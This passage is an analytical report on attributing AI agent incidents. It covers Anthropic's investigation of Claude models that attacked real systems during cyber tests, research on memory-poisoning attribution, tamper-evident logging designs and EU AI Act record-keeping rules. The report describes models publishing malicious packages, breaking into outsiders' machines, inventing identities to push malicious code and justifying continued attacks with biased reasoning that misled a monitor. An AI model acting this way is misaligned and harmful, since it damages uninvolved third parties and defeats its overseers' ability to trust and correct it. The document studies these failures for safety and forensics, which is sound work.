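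The proposal would have worked in July only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal runs. It covers customers' sessions, which are tied to accounts, but the July agents were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test. A search of customer accounts alone would have found nothing, and Hugging Face might then have wrongly ruled out OpenAI. Vendors would need to search internal runs too, which Chocron and colleagues do not discuss.

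The method also assumes an honest vendor, one that isn't colluding with the operator and hasn't been compromised. It therefore can't settle the case of the rival state, where the vendor would be a suspect and could report no match. It also can't trace an attacker that runs an openly downloadable model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did for its analysis, because no outside company then holds a log. A match identifies only an account, which someone may have opened with a stolen identity.

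Privacy is the objection most likely to stop vendors from joining. They would have to keep the text their customers send long enough to search it. If an authority submitted a paragraph from a leaked document as a mark, the search that finds a hacking agent could also find a person who pasted that paragraph into a chatbot. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and keep a record for audit. How well this protects people depends on who counts as an authority, and governments will disagree about that.

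### Marks or identifiers

The main alternative is to make agents identify themselves all the time, as ships do through AIS. An operator would register its agent, and the agent would show an identifier to every website or system it contacted. Chocron and colleagues see an advantage in their own method because it needs no "universal pre-registration". Ordinary users would stay anonymous unless an investigation reached them.

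Identifiers are faster than marks when the operator is honest. If a badly configured agent swamped a website, the site's owner could contact the operator within minutes, without planting marks or searching logs. A site could also refuse agents that carry no identifier, whereas marks help only once an agent is already causing trouble.

Identifiers work much less well against anyone trying to hide. The *Andromeda*'s charterer asked for a boat without AIS, and an attacker would likewise use an agent without an identifier. A ship without AIS still shows up on radar, but such an agent can look like an ordinary program or a person at a keyboard. Identifiers would probably not have exposed the intruder at Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers had no reason to label internet traffic from agents that were not supposed to have internet access, and the agents worked through other people's accounts and a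 server they had taken over, where a label attached at OpenAI would have been lost. The marks would have had a better chance of exposing the intruder, because they depend on what the model reads, whatever route the agent takes. Neither method would find an intelligence service that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

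## Why Claude models attacked real systems: Anthropic's two explanations

Hugging Face could see what its intruder had done but not whose agents they were. That same month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found break-ins by its own models in its own transcripts, so it was clear whose models were responsible. Anthropic has since given two explanations of why they did it. On 30 July 2026 it mainly blamed a badly configured test, but on 9 September it put far more of the blame on the models.

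### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

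Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant runs, and the agent missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, staff found another set of runs with internet access, which included an incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. These figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The second search is much better evidence than the first that no other incident as serious occurred, though it depends on how accurately Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts.

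All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts didn't list which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public models, as is usual in such tests.

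| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
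| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and copied user data | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Knocked out its own target by accident, tried eight times to abandon the task, then broke into an outsider's machine | The model used up its budget of text |

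### The explanation of July and the revision of September

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs an agent. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation and instructed them to break into systems. Designers of such exercises add realistic details on purpose, so a realistic target was not a clear warning by itself. The models' reasoning text, which they write before acting, kept describing the internet as simulated. The newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign.

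By the end of August the company had partly changed its explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the attacks to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The company did not yet know whether the models had realized that the internet was real, or had knowingly ignored the signs.

In its September assessment, Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, meaning that it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause, but it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had published its first account a week after it began investigating, and said the analysis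 was thin partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. Claude's reasoning text also misled one of the offline monitors that Anthropic tested on the incidents.

Anthropic's revision is unusual because the company started with a benign explanation and then found it inadequate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's second account is also easier to trust than its first because the revision went against the company's own interest. China's admission about the *Newnew Polar Bear* was easier to trust than its story about the storm for the same reason.

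### What the reasoning text showed

Anthropic's researchers began by reading what the models had written. Mythos 5 expressed doubt early, remarking at its 81st action that the registry's protection against bots looked like the real internet. At its next action, it wrote that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the environment was probably simulated. It thought so because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and because it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof of staging, although the date was correct.

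Across the transcript, Mythos 5's reasoning described what the model encountered as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address whether it was simulated in 27%. The reasoning clearly treated something as a sign of the real internet only three times.

The other transcripts show different reasoning. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company and its users were real, but treated them as part of the exercise because it could reach them and the name matched. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether its internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. The early Opus 4.6 never called anything simulated. It assumed the machines it found were part of the exercise, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

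Reading the models' reasoning text was not enough to decide between the two explanations. Anthropic had already quoted the "NOT okay" passage in July, when it argued for an operational failure. Both an honestly mistaken model and one making excuses could produce that passage, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. Models also leave things out of their reasoning text.

### Questioning a paused model

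A transcript records everything the model saw, so researchers can cut the transcript off at any point, add a question and see what the model answers. They can repeat this with different wording, and the model won't remember the earlier attempt. Finnish police could not question the officers of the *Eagle S* this way, because people remember earlier interviews.

When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 said they might in up to about 88% of answers shortly after it had settled on publishing the package. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero by the time it published the package. Self-justification may not explain the whole decline. The share dropped to near zero when the software condensed the older part of the transcript into a summary, and jumped back to about 40% when it did so again, so some of the change probably depends on what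 each summary kept.

When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of admissions rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

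Opus 4.7 said the company was real in 89% of its answers, and wrongly said it had authorisation in 75%. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it did not. The internal research model admitted at least some bias every time they asked about it, and in 28% of its answers it went on to conclude that the internet was real after all.

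Those perfect rates call for caution, because both questions were leading and language models tend to agree with the person asking. Anthropic also found that changing the wording changed the answers. The comparisons are more informative, because a model honestly reporting a fixed belief should not answer differently depending on who might be reading.

### Showing the evidence to a fresh instance

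The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise the real internet. They showed each result that Mythos 5's tools had returned during the incident, without anything that came before it, to a new instance of the same model. The new instances judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. For the internal research model's period of deliberation, the figure was 66%, compared with 31% in its own reasoning at the time.

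So both models had the ability, but something in their situation kept them from using it. The 79% and the three remarks in the original transcript are not quite comparable, because the new instances were asked directly and the original had to raise the question unprompted. The new instances also hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original a legitimate reason to doubt what it saw.

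Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much weight that reason deserved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt justifies odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each realistic result is twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results would favour the real internet by a factor of 1,024, bringing the odds to about even, and Mythos 5 saw many more than ten. But the results weren't independent, because a thorough replica would produce all of them. A careful agent would therefore have looked for something a replica could not easily fake. The internal research model ran such tests but misread them, and Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically.

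### Replaying the decision with different evidence

In resampling, researchers re-run a model from a chosen point in a transcript, with the evidence changed, to see whether it acts differently. This is the closest thing here to an experiment on the cause, because if a mistaken belief produced the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. The table shows the share of replays in which each model continued the attack.

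| Model and moment | Evidence unchanged | Evidence edited | Explicit statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, settling on its plan | About 45% | About 45%, with stronger signs that the system was real | 0% by the original route, after a line saying that the host was live on the public internet |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | 69% | 67%, with a registration record showing a business several years old | 23% with a notice on the site forbidding access, 0% with a prohibition from the operator |
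| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | 94.5% | 100%, with a fictitious company's name instead | 0%, when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the system was real |

For Mythos 5, the stronger signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its conduct stayed the same, which is the best single piece of evidence against the July explanation. In one replay it noted that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, "proceeding regardless". The model's view of its surroundings did matter at the extreme, where one blunt sentence stopped it from using the original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

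The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed, and thinks a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

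Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof made no difference, but permission did. The figures in the table count any contact with the company's system, including browsing its public pages. If only attempts to change data, scan the system or get past a login are counted, the share fell from 21% to 2% once the notice appeared. The model questioned ownership or authorisation on its own in just 1.5% of replays.

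The internal research model's results undercut Anthropic's most encouraging example. In July the company had pointed out that this model stopped by itself, but in replays of up to ten actions it did so only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If a replay that ignored the company's name once would go on ignoring it, the figure would stay near 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

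When the researchers rewrote the instructions so that this model could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay that started when its target went down. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. In the longer replays, a Claude model made up the tools' responses, which may have differed slightly from the originals. The replays also began partway through, so the model could see its earlier conduct and may have been continuing a pattern. Adding text can itself change the result. When the researchers inserted a neutral sentence into the internal model's reasoning, the share of replays that stopped rose from 5.5% to 14%. The sentence saying that the system was real stopped every replay, an effect much too large to explain this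 way, but added text alone could explain a difference of a few percentage points.

Anthropic did not resample the early Opus 4.6, since it had found that incident late and this was an early version of an older model.

### Signals inside the model

The remaining method is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Anthropic used one tool that describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language and another that scores how closely the activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

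While Mythos 5 was writing that its environment was simulated, the word-scoring tool detected terms of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The paragraph tool produced a description along the lines of "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which the reasoning text mentioned a simulation. Both results are consistent with the model being less sure internally than its writing suggested, but both are weak evidence. The difference in the first result is small. The paragraph tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so the second result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same description for a system that really was simulated.

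The same tool described 103 of Mythos 5's 2,430 denials as rationalisations. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation, which is that a model arguing that its surroundings are simulated is literally building a case for carrying on, so the tool may only have been describing the text. For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not touch a real target and then went on with its task. It did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That comparison is a little more persuasive, but it rests on only ten answers.

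Anthropic says it trusts the reasoning text and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This fits poorly with its admission about July, and the resampling seems to have been at least as important to its argument. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its researchers disagreed over what it would mean for a model to hold a belief, a question that a court doesn't have to settle before deciding what a ship's captain knew.

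### What in the training might explain it

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It found milder versions, in which a model argued its way around a rule, in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes for its recent models. If training were rewarding this habit, the rate should have risen as training went on, but it did not.

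In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website and excused it by correctly noting that the site wasn't real. Models that spend most of their training in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain quite well why the models mistook real systems for simulated ones, but less well why they were willing to do damage.

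Anthropic also now calls it a mistake to have left out of Mythos 5's training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It had trained one version with these exercises and one without, and released the one without, which staff preferred using. In a later experiment, researchers took Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued with more exercises of this kind. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

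### Was the misconfiguration enough?

Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet as intended, and its two explanations agree on this. It is harder to tell whether the faulty set-up alone would have led any capable model to do much the same.

There is a good case that the test set-up caused the attacks. The models had instructions to attack, no list of forbidden systems and false information about the internet. Two of them had a task that had become impossible, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times with a command that did not work. In the replays, nearly every correction to the set-up also corrected the behaviour, including a prohibition from the operator, a working exit and one plain sentence about the public internet. The problem may also have affected other companies' models. ITPro, which published Kelly's *Anthropic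 reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, has also named Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta and OpenAI. If several companies' models misbehaved in one firm's tests, that is a strong reason to suspect the tests.

But models placed in the same position behaved very differently. Anthropic put other models in the position Mythos 5 was in when it settled on its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 every time. The set-up was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. Newer models didn't always hold back more often. At the internal research model's decision point, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

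In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents without the false statement about the internet, deliberately giving them access. Lemieux and Abouzeid count 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 43 runs, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Mythos 5 invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute told The Record that its own choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Some of its prompts were wrong, though agents with correct prompts sometimes acted the same way. Even so, Mythos 5 clearly could attack outsiders without a wrongly open connection.

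The raw numbers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, led to the first three incidents, so the possibility of internet access alone was far from enough to cause an incident. But most of the 141,006 runs probably never combined an open connection with a task the model could not finish, and nobody has published how many did.

The explanation seems to differ between the models. The faulty set-up explains most of what happened with the early Opus 4.6, which kept trying to leave. Opus 4.7 needed a boundary and respected one when it appeared, although a human tester who had recognised a real company would surely have asked about it. The set-up does not fully explain Mythos 5's conduct, because that conduct stayed the same when the model's stated view of its surroundings changed. Engineers can repair the test by sealing the network and writing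 clear limits into the prompt, but neither fix would change how the model behaves the next time something is left open.

Whether Anthropic has fixed the problem in its newer models is also disputed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning text correctly called the environment fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits better training for the improvement, while the institute suspects that newer models may notice more often that they are being tested. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a simulation.

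### How confident anyone can be about the cause

For each AI incident they study, Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate their confidence that an AI agent performed the actions and their confidence in the stated reason. They rate Anthropic's four incidents high on the first and "medium (revised)" on the second. A high rating on the reason requires a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. They also treat reasoning text as the agent's account of itself, not as a record of its motive. They point out that the finding about who acted did not change between July and September.

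A medium rating seems right for the four incidents taken together. Anthropic's replays are controlled comparisons, which most of the other incidents in the study lack, but the company ran them on its own models, and other AI models graded most of the results. Separate ratings for each model would be more informative, because the evidence on Opus 4.7 and authorisation is fairly strong, while the evidence on the early Opus 4.6 consists of its reasoning text and some follow-up questions.

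Independent corroboration would have to come from METR, the evaluation organisation whose staff helped review OpenAI's transcripts. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with Anthropic that gave it access to a wide range of transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, so a quick inquiry could have finished in early November. On 23 November METR's updates page listed no report on the incidents, and Lemieux and Abouzeid, writing that month, described the review as under way.

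METR has access, but the public may not see the evidence it finds. In a separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Transcripts of failed tests are probably less commercially sensitive than research methods, though some would identify the victims.

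Anthropic has published the lightly redacted Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's reading of it. An outsider would need access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards to repeat the replays, and a copy of the model's weights to examine the activations.

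## What an AI agent's records must contain

Anthropic could replay its models' decisions because it had kept their transcripts and still had the models. Many organisations that use AI agents keep only a log of each session, and some have no access to the model. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested what automatic methods can learn from such logs when someone has planted a false entry in the agents' memory.

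### Sixty-four failures with a known cause

The researchers set up three AI agents with a shared memory store to write reports for a company's executives. One looked up policies, another summarised them and the third wrote the report. Data-protection rules barred the agents from including details such as customer or patient numbers. The store held 90 genuine documents. In each test the researchers added one false entry and compared the reports with those the agents wrote without it.

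Of the 70 false entries the researchers tried, 65 made forbidden details more common in the reports. They then used the logs of 64 such cases to test three automatic methods for finding the cause of a failure. They had planted the entries, so they knew the correct answer was "memory" every time.

| How the method reads the log | Answer "memory" | Answer "model" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
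| In halves, narrowing down to where the failure began | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| One step at a time | 0 | 0 | 64 |

A company that acted on the halving method's answer would make the wrong repair by retraining a sound model. Ahad and colleagues expect an undecided answer to lead to retraining too, though they did not study how organisations respond.

The score of 0 out of 64 sounds worse than it is. Memory was the cause in every case, so a method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%. Ahad and colleagues ran no cases in which the memory was clean and the model was misaligned. If the halving method answers "model" in those cases too, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives an investigator no evidence. The researchers also compare the scores with the 53.5% that earlier work achieved on ordinary failures, but that figure measures how often a method named the right agent out of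 several, not whether it correctly blamed memory or the model.

### What the logs left out

The logs showed that the agents had read the false entry, and in 59 of the 65 cases the main model's reasoning text cited it as its authority. But the logs did not show where the entry had come from. It sat among 90 genuine documents with no source label, so it looked like another company policy.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can tell a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, but it holds only for investigators who study the model's behaviour and cannot check the documents it read. The proof replaces the false entry with harmless filler and treats the two logs as indistinguishable. A log that includes the text the agents retrieved would contain the filler in one case and the entry in the other. An investigator could then ask the department that supposedly wrote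 the entry whether it did.

The researchers had more success with a test that removes one memory entry at a time and reruns the agents until the harm stops. It found the false entry in 21 of 24 cases in which the harm recurred and raised no false alarms in 14 clean cases. In the three cases it missed, the main model kept writing patient identifiers after the entry was gone, apparently because earlier reports saved in the same store were full of clinical terms. The researchers ran the evaluation six times, with adjustments, and reported the first run that met all their targets, so 21 of 24 probably overstates the test's accuracy. With only 14 clean cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19%.

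The set-up was also limited to small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests used one software framework. The measured amount of harm depends on how it is counted. A search for exact matches found forbidden details in about 19% of outputs, while an AI judge that also looked for paraphrases found them in 88%.

### Eight records and the explanations they separate

The table lists the records that would have helped in that experiment and in the incidents at Hugging Face and Anthropic.

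| Record | What to keep | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of every input | Who or what supplied each message, file and web page, and when | A planted instruction and a genuine one |
| Memory and its changes | The memory as the agent read it, and every edit with its author | Memory poisoning and misaligned conduct |
| Tool calls and results | The exact request and the exact reply | A faulty or hostile tool and a bad decision by the model |
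| Permissions | What the agent could do at that moment, and who had allowed it | An agent that overstepped a limit and a limit that nobody set |
| Model version and settings | An identifier that changes whenever the model does, the standing instructions, and the settings for random choices | A faulty update and a long-standing trait |
| Environment configuration | Network access, active safeguards and software versions | Misaligned conduct and a badly sealed test |
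| Clock | Times that outside systems can confirm | A cause and an event that came too late to be one |
| Copies the agent cannot alter | A duplicate of all the above, outside the agent's reach | What the agent did and what it later wrote about it |

A label showing where data came from helps only if it lasts. Ahad and colleagues tested an existing security system that tracks the origin of data within a session. It lost the label in 101 of 110 cases once the session ended. When they stored the label with the document itself, it survived in all 55 checks.

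Investigators need the history of an agent's memory as well as its contents, because an agent may summarise a false entry and save the summary, which then looks like the agent's own work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair entries derived from a bad one after someone has deleted the original.

If each run's configuration had recorded whether the internet connection was open, Anthropic would have avoided most of its searching through old transcripts, provided that someone had measured the connection instead of copying the intended setting.

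The agent's reasoning text is also worth keeping, but only as a source of leads, because Anthropic's first account went wrong by relying on it.

### A cancelled repair ship

In an invented case, a cable company uses an AI agent to book repair ships. At 02:14 the agent cancels a ship due to sail that morning, which delays a repair by two weeks. It tells staff that the price exceeded the company's spending limit, but the finance department has never set one. The company had updated the model two days earlier, so most people with only the session log would blame the update.

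The record of tool calls shows that the booking system returned a price of €410,000. The shipowner's quote gives the same figure, so the tool worked. The copy of the agent's memory from 02:14 contains a note setting a limit of €400,000, so the agent did not invent the rule. According to the origin record, the note came in a file that a supplier's account uploaded in March. The history shows that the agent put the rule into one of its own summaries in April.

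The company reruns the decision 20 times under each condition. With both notes in memory, the old model cancels the ship 18 times and the new one 17 times. Without the notes, each model cancels once. The notes, rather than the update, explain the cancellation. The company must delete both notes, since the April summary alone would be enough to cause another cancellation.

The permissions record shows that since January the agent could cancel any booking without a person's approval. This fault in the company's own upkeep allowed a bad note to lead to the loss of the ship's booking. The configuration confirms that the agent was working in the live booking system as intended, which rules out a test connected to it by mistake. The shipowner's server logged the cancellation at the same minute, and the company's outside copy matches the agent's log, so nobody has changed the recorded order of events.

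The cause is now clear, but the intent is not. The supplier may have planted the note or uploaded its own purchasing policy by mistake. The note predates the cable break by three months, so nobody wrote it to delay this repair, but someone could have written it to delay any expensive repair. As with a dragged anchor, the evidence that would settle this is elsewhere, in the supplier's emails and its account's login records.

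### Collecting the evidence before it disappears

The cable company had all eight records. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a procedure for investigators who lack some of them. It has four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) and describes what the developer (white-box access), the firm using the model (grey-box access) and an outsider such as a regulator (black-box access) can do in each.

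Investigators should collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, provided they can reach it, even if a more durable item would tell them more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule from ordinary digital forensics and rank AI evidence from the most fleeting to the most lasting:

1. The working state in the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The full text the model received, including its standing instructions and retrieved documents.
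3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit.
4. The memory of the servers that run the agent.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document store the agent searches.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its own memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the record of how the developer made the model.

The people an incident harms usually have the least access to this evidence. The items at the top of the list are lost unless someone was already recording them, and the developer holds those at the bottom. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the first item is largely unobtainable with current tools.

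They also identify model version attestation, a record that hardly anyone can supply today. It is a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it. Developers can update a model without telling customers, so without attestation a regulator may spend months testing a model that did not cause the harm.

The paper applies the four phases to its hypothetical financial adviser. The firm that uses the assistant freezes its document store and exports its logs with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The firm shows that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the bad advice and that its transaction checks ran as configured. The developer preserves the weights and traces the advice to poisoned fine-tuning data. The regulator, which has only transcripts and a version name, learns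 that the developer has since updated the model. The final report bases its confidence ratings on each party's access, from high for the poisoned data to low for the regulator's observations.

The example explains the procedure well but can't show that it works, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the cause themselves. They have not evaluated the procedure on a set of real investigations, and call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". The high confidence is also open to challenge because it depends on methods for linking behaviour to particular training data, which they describe as often approximate in large models.

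### HANSARD and the untrusted recorder

Preserving logs after an incident helps only if the logs were accurate to begin with. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents may expect an investigation and that part of the logging system may be colluding with them, so it moves the recording out of the agents' reach.

1. Before the agents start work, the organisation running them publishes a signed profile. It lists which channels it will record, which it will not, and how long it will keep the results. Investigators can later distinguish evidence that nobody ever collected from evidence that has gone missing.
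2. Separate recorders sit at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the handing of a task from one agent to another. The recorders are not AI agents, so instructions hidden in the text cannot steer them.
3. Each entry gets a serial number and a hash that depends on the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, the hashes no longer match. If someone deletes number 4,118, the jump from 4,117 to 4,119 gives it away. The recorders continuously publish a summary hash to a public log.
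4. Software links the entries into a graph of which input reached which agent and what the agent did with it. The recorder labels the origin of each input, and the agent cannot change the label. The agent's own explanation goes into the graph as a document, never as evidence of a cause.
5. After an incident, investigators replay the events with one element removed and see whether the harm still occurs.

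The same record can also raise alarms while the agents are working, for example when an agent saves something that depends on an untrusted source without any recorded check. In the repair ship case, this alarm would have sounded in April, two months before the cancellation, when the agent copied the supplier's rule into its summary.

The replays run into a problem when several agents could have done the same thing. Sardianos and colleagues call it attribution laundering: agents spread a harmful act among interchangeable members, so that removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Their answer is to compare the effect of removing everyone with the effects of removing the agents one at a time:

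ρ = [v(all) − sum of v(each)] / v(all)

Here v is the fall in the probability of harm when investigators remove an agent or a group. Suppose three interchangeable agents could each send a damaging command. Removing any one lowers the probability by only 0.05, because another sends the command instead, while removing all three lowers it by 1. Then ρ = (1 − 0.15)/1 = 0.85, so the group produced the harm even though no single agent was essential. If the three form a chain in which each is essential, removing any one lowers the probability by 1, as does removing all three, and ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

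To show what one agent contributed, investigators can replay the incident with the other agents' actions unchanged. If agent A sent the command while B and C did nothing, investigators keep B and C idle in the replay. Removing A then prevents the harm, which makes A a cause.

The measure would suit a case like Hugging Face, where losing one agent among hundreds would have made little difference. But engineers often run duplicate agents so that work continues when one fails, and this also produces a high ρ. Sardianos and colleagues have not worked out which values of ρ should cause concern.

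Their design also limits what investigators may claim, according to the evidence they hold and the preparations someone made beforehand.

| Evidence | What investigators may claim | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|
| An account pieced together from an ordinary log | A hypothesis | None |
| A sealed record with no gaps, from one recorder | What the record contains | Recording points and alarm thresholds declared in advance |
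| The same, plus replays with an element removed | What caused the harm | The same, plus saved settings and tool results for replay |
| The same, plus independent records at another organisation | Which person or organisation was behind the agent | A standing agreement to publish hashes across organisations |

This scale is stricter than the 2026 cases seem to require. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have sealed its records in this way, so Anthropic's replays and the match between Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's would count only as sources of hypotheses. The scale reduces the risk of naming the wrong party on weak evidence, but it undervalues agreement between unsealed records that nobody could have coordinated.

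Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system". Nobody has built it or measured how much it would slow the agents down. It also can't detect activity on a channel that no recorder covers.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, run on five models, that reads an agent's recorded trace and identifies the stage that failed, such as planning, memory or a tool. It does this partly by comparing each step with a hidden correct answer, such as the hotel booking that the agent should have found in its memory. That works in a benchmark, but an investigator of a real incident has no such answers and would need a record of where a memory came from to judge whether it was genuine.

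### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and systems in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. An amending regulation of July 2026 delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

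| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Organisations using the system also keep logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
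| 73 | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption. A provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule would discourage the mistake in the memory experiment, where the obvious response was to retrain the model. However, the article applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

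aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, the logs must allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, for which Article 12 lists the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. The provider of the agents in the memory experiment could log every report they wrote, keep no record of where their documents came from, and still claim to comply.

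Many agents will fall outside these articles. The cable company's booking agent would count as high-risk only if it were a safety component of critical infrastructure, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems meant only for purposes such as service efficiency or automation. The Act also does not cover purely military systems.

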